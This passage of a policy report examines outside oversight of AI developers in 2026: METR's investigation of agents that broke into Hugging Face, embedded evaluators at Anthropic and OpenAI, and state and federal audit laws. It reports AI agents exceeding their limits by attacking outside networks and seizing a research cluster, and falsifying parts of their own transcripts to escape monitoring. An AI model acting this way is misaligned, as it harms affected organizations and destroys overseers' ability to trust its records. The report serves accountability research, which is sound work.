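Even excluding Google, one supplier's mistake affected at least three major developers. Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations for a model before its release, usually in 48 to 72 hours. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Incidents this rare are hard to find by reading samples of transcripts, particularly when the transcripts are full of hacking the model is supposed to do.

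Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has a stake in the question as the head of an organization that promotes independent verification of AI companies. The argument fits the Anthropic cases well, because neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in itself, though it might not have learned who was responsible without OpenAI's help.

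A company's first account of an incident can also be wrong when the company discloses it voluntarily. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then ran experiments that changed the evidence available to the model, and by September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task and that Claude's behavior was misaligned. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

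### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 28, METR published a proposal for investigating serious AI incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working as a METR contractor, carried out the investigation. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings, but METR's team published its own report.

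The agreement set out seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned, whether they had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the one about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behavior. It also set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's network, in which agents gained control of a research cluster on July 19.

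METR also couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the report's claims. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI to judge whether its repairs are adequate.

What METR could find depended on how much evidence it received. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 80 transcripts. It later supplied about 200 more, but METR suspected that most of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI checked and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of that activity. It invited the team back for two more two-day visits, and on the last one it brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that this final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the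 main message board.

The team learned only on this last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. It found falsified parts in about 7% of the transcripts, and the changes all appeared to be small trials. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR would have missed this finding, which matters to anyone who monitors AI agents by reading their transcripts.

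Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. Using another company's model for some of the analysis could have reduced this risk, but METR doesn't say in its report whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

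The investigators also couldn't query the main research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could still study what its agents had written, but couldn't change a detail of the situation to see whether the model would behave differently. Experiments of that kind led Anthropic to revise its view of Mythos 5.

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version, so METR had to paraphrase the others.

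Readers disagreed about how much these terms mattered. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader praised the investigators' work but objected that OpenAI's editorial control made the word "independent" misleading. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back when the evidence proved insufficient. The investigation produced findings that OpenAI had reason to dislike, and METR disclosed the restrictions in detail. But it covered only the agents' behavior during one week, so it can't serve as an audit of OpenAI.

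Anthropic has also chosen METR to investigate its four incidents, under a broader agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. So one organization proposed how such investigations should work, carried out the first for OpenAI, and is doing the next for Anthropic. METR's experience should make it better at these investigations, but a weakness in its methods could affect the public's understanding of both companies.

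### Complaints about personal ties

By September, METR's growing role had drawn criticism. In the Axios report *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) wrote that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety.

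Curi gave two examples of company ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR published its report on August 26 and Axios covered the appointment on September 9, which fits this account but doesn't show when OpenAI and Christiano first discussed the position. If they did so during the investigation, the investigator could have had a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that they did.

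A personal tie is a reason to check an investigator's work, but it isn't evidence that the work is biased. Better evidence would be an important fact that the investigators knew and left out, or a conclusion that their transcripts contradicted, but Curi reported neither. The link to effective altruism is even weaker evidence of favoritism toward OpenAI, because concern about catastrophic AI risk could just as easily make an investigator harsher. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, so a rule against all such ties might exclude many of the people qualified to investigate.

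A footnote in METR's report gives more direct evidence of outside influence. In it, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan had described the same pressure to Axios in July, saying that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side."

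Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the investigation, and couldn't have analyzed as much material in the time available without it.

A second investigator with the same transcripts could check whether METR had been too lenient, but the 30 excerpts in METR's report aren't enough for that. Anthropic has allowed this kind of check for one of its own incidents by publishing the transcript in which Mythos 5 released its malicious software.

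## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Within three weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Six organizations now have such a role at one or both companies, on very different terms.

### Access before September 2026

Until then, developers decided how much access outside evaluators got. In 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC Evals as saying it couldn't reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training on particular tasks). METR later called its early work with developers informal pilots and argued for formal arrangements with commitments on access. In a comment on *AI companies aren't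 really using external evaluators*, someone at SecureBio wrote that the nonprofit wanted to test models before release but, without a government mandate, had to wait for individual companies to arrange it.

Access had improved somewhat by 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo points out that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that an outsider who can only send prompts to a model learns little about that monitoring or those procedures.

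These tests also had a narrow purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm or support claims about capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who starts from the company's claims may miss problems the company hasn't thought of.

Time was short as well, sometimes only a few days, and brief tests continue alongside the new arrangements.

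A few exercises went deeper. In March and October 2026, METR published the results of two in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. In both exercises, the testers found new vulnerabilities, which testing a model alone could not have revealed.

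Even so, METR had to design its work around what companies would accept. In its early 2026 pilot with four developers, METR offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. METR acknowledged that it did this partly because it needed good relationships with companies.

### The September commitments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors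 whom regulators place inside some banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge seems weaker than Altman's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He thinks the program plausibly meets the accord but not the promise.

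### What each evaluator gets

Anthropic named its evaluators in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table gives the main terms, with a dash where they are unclear.

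| Evaluator | Access | Staff and time | Payment | Right to publish | What the company can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people | None, but free model use | Yes, with no company veto | Non-public information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Has reviewed a recent risk report | — | — | — | — |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | — | Anthropic pays | Details unsettled in September | Details unsettled in September |
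| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Six people, four months | — | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Interpretability researchers | — | Some findings | — |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | None | — | — |
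| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks, with staff OpenAI approves | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Yes, but nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR, which works inside Anthropic, has the broadest access. Its six staff there have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some of the evidence for them.

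OpenAI has given each evaluator a narrower assignment. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. A narrow assignment is easier to complete in a few months than a general inspection, but evaluators may have trouble following evidence that leads outside it.

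Transluce says its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

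OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

Apollo can publish what it learns in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo considers the right to explain these limits an essential part of the pilot. Readers would then know that a gap existed, but not what an employee had said. The rule does protect OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or rumor published as fact.

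The restriction on internal-only models could matter more. Transluce will have access to at least one, but can publish results only about released models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, it couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

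Goodfire's role is closer to technical assistance. Its researchers will analyze models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct training, and their main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a possible buyer.

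### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the first major result of this kind of access on November 5, 2026, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. The study took about 27 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

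METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and wouldn't have been surprised if the improvement were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

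METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, 80% of the increase is 0.8 of the old rate, so Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without this extra contribution from AI. The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend, because METR believes other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

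The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

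In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. If METR had wanted only to please Anthropic, it would probably have left this out.

Readers can check some of METR's reasoning. They can compare the benchmark trend with the scores of released models, see how much the answer changes under other assumptions, and consult METR's table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's conclusions about risk. Readers also can't judge whether METR interviewed the right people or drew the right lessons from their answers.

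This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A second team that saw the same material could therefore reach a different conclusion, even if both teams were careful and honest.

METR also has to decide which redactions readers need to know about. In its early 2026 pilot, METR called this a subjective judgment. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR didn't consider these redactions important enough to mention individually.

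Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic has sped up its research could help competitors do the same and make the danger worse. But almost any good evidence of faster research could help a competitor, so the same reason could justify withholding most of that evidence indefinitely.

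People are already relying on METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment led many people to expect very advanced AI sooner. NPR reports that it raised concern about AI systems building their own successors, which some people want new regulation to address. A second embedded evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's work without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

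### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter on September 18, before either company had announced its full list of evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for METR, SecureBio or Transluce, which stand to gain from the access it demands. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they called for at least the following:

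1. Evaluators should be independent, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies should bring in several organizations with different expertise, and encourage them to share their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and should protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
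4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that such findings can't put at risk.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions for carrying out an evaluation. The Forum cites METR's early 2026 pilot and work by SecureBio and Transluce as early uses. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare restrictions across companies more easily, but companies would still be free to impose them. The Forum wants conditions like those in AEF-1 to become enforceable.

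None of the arrangements clearly meets all five conditions. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the Forum wants, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a much broader category than the Forum's list. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce has the same problem. OpenAI has brought in several evaluators, as the Forum recommends, but its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none is mainly about biological weapons.

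METR's independence is harder to judge. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed the social ties and its use of a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

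Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. The disagreement suggests that METR doesn't simply defer to the company, but it doesn't address the point about authority. Regulators can send supervisors into a bank without its permission, whereas METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees.

Broad access doesn't guarantee useful evidence either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of how to get useful results from outside access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why repeatability is hard to achieve. Interviews and internal records made the assessment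 more informative than any public benchmark, but outsiders can't repeat the interviews or examine the records.

### The same evaluators or new ones

The seven arrangements involve six organizations, because METR works with both companies. METR, SecureBio, Apollo and Transluce were established outside evaluators before September. Accenture and Goodfire are newcomers, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. So far, the commitments have mostly given the same few evaluators deeper access. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, which has direct experience of an AI attack.

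Deeper access still helps. Apollo could not have studied OpenAI's training records from outside, and neither could additional evaluators who were able to test only finished models. But deeper access also means more work for METR, which is assessing both companies while investigating Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. Money may be less of a problem than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is almost five times what it had sought for the year, though some of it may be for later years. Experienced staff whom companies will trust with their secrets are probably harder to find.

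Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, could make the field much larger. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If the spending is even and none of it is counted twice, that is at least $400 million a year, about four and a half times the UK institute's budget. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, which will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic also expects Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI to add a different perspective, which evaluators who mostly study catastrophic risk may lack.

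The money can't quickly increase the number of experienced virologists or researchers who understand scheming. If Accenture hires them from METR, SecureBio or the government institutes, the field will gain a new organization but few new experts. Training new people would add more capacity but take longer. The companies describe the $1 billion figures as expected investments in capacity, so they may not spend all of the money on testing models.

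Accenture's independence is a more immediate concern. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a business group with Accenture devoted to its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. This looks like the kind of other significant business the Forum wanted to rule out. A damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, even if its evaluators' pay didn't depend on what they found.

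Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluations. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, which gives it some protection that a small nonprofit wouldn't have. Work for other AI developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's evaluation fees, but it would still have a large business built around Claude.

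## Programs and laws meant to bring in more evaluators

A developer funded Accenture's entry into the field. Earlier newcomers mostly entered through grants, prizes and public contracts, which can pay for a new test but can't give its writers access to an unreleased model. Since April 2026, four American states have passed laws on outside audits or on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated safety criteria. A bill in Congress would license IVOs nationally. None of these measures has produced a licensed or designated evaluator yet.

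### Grants, prizes and contracts

Open Philanthropy issued its first call for tests of AI agents in November 2023. The resulting grants funded Cybench and FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, which government institutes soon used to examine unreleased models. Anthropic later added Cybench to its own cyber evaluations.

A second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in April 2025. Open Philanthropy sought harder tests of AI abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, research on how to test and predict AI abilities, and better access for outside evaluators. It promised "substantial funding" for ambitious proposals but gave no total.

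Open Philanthropy set demanding conditions for new tests. The tasks would probably have to challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer, and applicants had to keep some questions private. Open Philanthropy had good reason to insist on difficulty. Leading models had scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out, and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Open Philanthropy cited. But a team without connections to top virologists or hackers would have struggled to write a convincing proposal.

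The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Its grants for independent safety research have gone to Apollo and SecureBio, among others. The Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks through its SafeBench competition, whose winners included Cybench. The UK institute has more than £15 million for outside researchers and has also run an open request for new evaluations. The EU's AI Office offered about €9 million, in six lots, for technical help with evaluating risks, and METR and SecureBio now have contracts with the office. Anthropic made its own call for outside tests in 2024.

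The stated amounts total roughly $40 million over several years. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest about ten times as much every year, if they spend evenly. The $40 million excludes Open Philanthropy's grants, which may well be larger than all the rest.

The Cybench team, FutureHouse, METR, Apollo and SecureBio stand out among the recipients because their tests or reports are in regular use. Only the Cybench team and FutureHouse were new to testing for dangerous capabilities. This sample is small and favors well-known names, so a full list of small grants would probably contain more newcomers. But neither newcomer has become a regular tester of unreleased models or has a role inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The money seems to have added more people who write tests than people whom developers allow to run them.

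The newcomers also share funders with the established evaluators. Open Philanthropy backed both newcomers as well as Apollo. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic backers include the Packard Foundation, which also supports METR, and Jaan Tallinn, who also supports Epoch AI. Government money is the main exception, but much of the publicly traceable money went to organizations already doing this work.

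### Barriers that money doesn't remove

A team with a grant and a good test still needs a developer's permission to test a model before its release. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that this access would become harder to get as developers tightened security around their models. Developers prefer evaluators with a record of handling secrets well, but an evaluator can build that record only by getting access. A newcomer can test public models, which shows that it can measure something but not that it can keep an unreleased model's details confidential.

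Security is also expensive. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends physical and computer security checks on evaluators and their staff before they receive confidential information. These checks are sensible, but their cost, which would be minor for Accenture, could use up much of a three-person team's grant. Cyber evaluators also need test networks that models can't escape from, and after the incidents of summer 2026, developers will probably want proof that evaluators have such networks.

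In biology, the secrecy of existing tests also holds newcomers back. They may spend months writing questions that SecureBio already has, or miss subjects that nobody covers. If they write something new and dangerous, they have to store it safely and find qualified reviewers.

The need for a reputation might be the easiest barrier to lower. No recognized body certifies AI evaluators, so developers and governments have to rely on past work and personal recommendations. The same paper suggests testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories sometimes test examiners, by slipping simulated cases into their normal work to measure accuracy. An unknown team that did well could show its skill without having connections at a developer such as OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and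 funding. Either plan would take time, and someone would first have to define what a competent evaluator can do.

### Four state laws

Only the Illinois law requires developers to hire anyone.

| Law | Enacted | What it does | Cap on evaluators | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | April 2026 | Orders a study of IVOs | — | — |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Creates a voluntary pilot | Five | Starts October 2027 |
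| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Requires annual audits of large developers | None | Audits start January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Creates a voluntary state designation | None | Criteria due by January 2028 |

Virginia's law does the least. It directs the state's Technology and Science Commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Fathom, an organization that promotes them.

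Connecticut's pilot is probably the easiest for newcomers to enter, because applicants propose much of the standard themselves. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant chooses the harms it will check for, defines an acceptable level of risk, and sets measurable targets. The harms can include privacy violations and ordinary injuries, so an organization could qualify without specialists in fields such as virology.

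However, developers don't have to take part, and the benefit to them is small. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the company can show the court that an IVO had verified its model for that kind of harm, but it can't use the verification against the state's attorney general. The law provides no dedicated budget, so the Department of Consumer Protection must run the pilot with whatever money is available. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will have at most 15 months of results.

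California does not limit how many independent verification organizations (IVOs) it can designate. The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for designating them. The agency must consider, among other things, an applicant's technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the company it assesses. The company can pay the IVO at market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

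A designation could help an unknown evaluator by giving it something official to show customers. But no developer has to hire an IVO, and the law gives IVOs no right of access to models. Existing organizations will also have a good opportunity to influence the criteria. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consider standards that auditors and AI developers have already written.

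Illinois will create guaranteed demand for compliance audits, which are a different kind of work from model evaluation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the law. California and New York also require large developers to report on safety, but their laws don't require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

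The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework, follows it, and publishes the required reports, but it doesn't have to test a model. For example, it could find that a company skipped a biology test it had promised to run, but it would have no duty to judge the quality of that test. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company will need to arrange only as much outside testing as it promises.

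Ordinary audit firms may therefore benefit most. The law requires auditors to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring a few specialists before 2028, which would bring a new kind of organization into the field. Audit firms know more than most AI researchers do about internal controls and conflicts of interest, but their entry wouldn't produce more people who can write a test for scheming.

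The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the law doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only ownership, Anthropic could hire Accenture, but a broader reading might rule Accenture out because of its large business built around Claude.

### The federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, goes further than any of the state laws because it would require outside evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Representatives from both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in committee as of early September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

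The bill sets two levels of requirements. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from models used only inside the company, and would report to the government at least every six months.

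Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have a legal right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, although developers could impose narrow security and confidentiality rules. This would remove one of the largest barriers to new evaluators, because an evaluator that no developer had ever invited in could get access once it had a license and a client.

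An IVO would still depend on developers for business, because each developer would choose its own IVO. Developers might also have very few to choose from. The requirement would take effect one year after the Commerce Department licensed its first IVO with room for a client, or later for a developer that crossed the threshold afterward. A single license would therefore begin the one-year period for every developer already above the threshold. If the department had licensed only one or two IVOs by the end of that year, the law itself would have concentrated the work in them.

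There might not be enough work to attract many new organizations. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If six developers each needed two reports a year, and each report covered three subjects as demanding as METR's, the total would be 36 studies and 972 person-weeks a year, or about 21 people working 46 weeks each. Real assessments could take several times as long. Even so, the existing evaluators and Accenture could do much of the work by expanding, if the licensing rules let them.

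The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, IVOs would have been licensed by the federal AI testing center, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The later bill gives that job to an under secretary of commerce for AI security. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that the draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of willful misconduct, and would have overridden some state AI laws. Protection from lawsuits would matter most to small evaluators, which couldn't afford to defend a case after a disaster, but it would also weaken one incentive to be careful.

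Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. OpenAI, however, later supported mandatory outside reviews under the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI already has relationships with several evaluators, so the requirement might burden it less than it would a developer that has none. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

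### Who could get a license

Some of the FRONTIER Act's conditions would favor established evaluators. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, measurements, methods and staff qualifications, and the under secretary would have to find every part adequate. METR or SecureBio could submit methods that developers and governments already use, while a new organization would have to develop its own, probably before it had any income from assessments.

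An applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole, which could be harder for established evaluators. Irregular and Apollo charge developers for their work, OpenAI has covered SecureBio's testing costs, and METR depends on free use of developers' models. The rules couldn't sensibly exclude all income from developers, since developers would be the IVOs' clients. If the Commerce Department counted past contracts or free computing against an applicant, it could disqualify many of the people with relevant experience, but ignoring those ties would leave the independence condition with little meaning.

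*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes adding a rule that bars IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, as American law does for financial auditors. Apollo might then have to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it the Watcher monitoring product.

The penalty for failure could also discourage newcomers. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This gives IVOs a good reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also to list every weakness they can think of and to avoid unfamiliar methods. Losing its license might force a small evaluator with one main client to close, while a large consulting firm could survive the loss.

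Subcontracting would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field. A licensed IVO could hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it, so a university group could contribute a cyber test without running a whole organization. The specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. In biology, though, several IVOs could hire SecureBio because few others can do the work. The government might then count five licensed evaluators even though all five relied on SecureBio's judgment about biological weapons.

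## Shared blind spots and single points of failure across the cases

A correlated blind spot is a danger that several evaluators miss because they share a cause of error. For example, if five licensed evaluators all hired SecureBio for their biology work, one mistake by SecureBio could appear in all five reports.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

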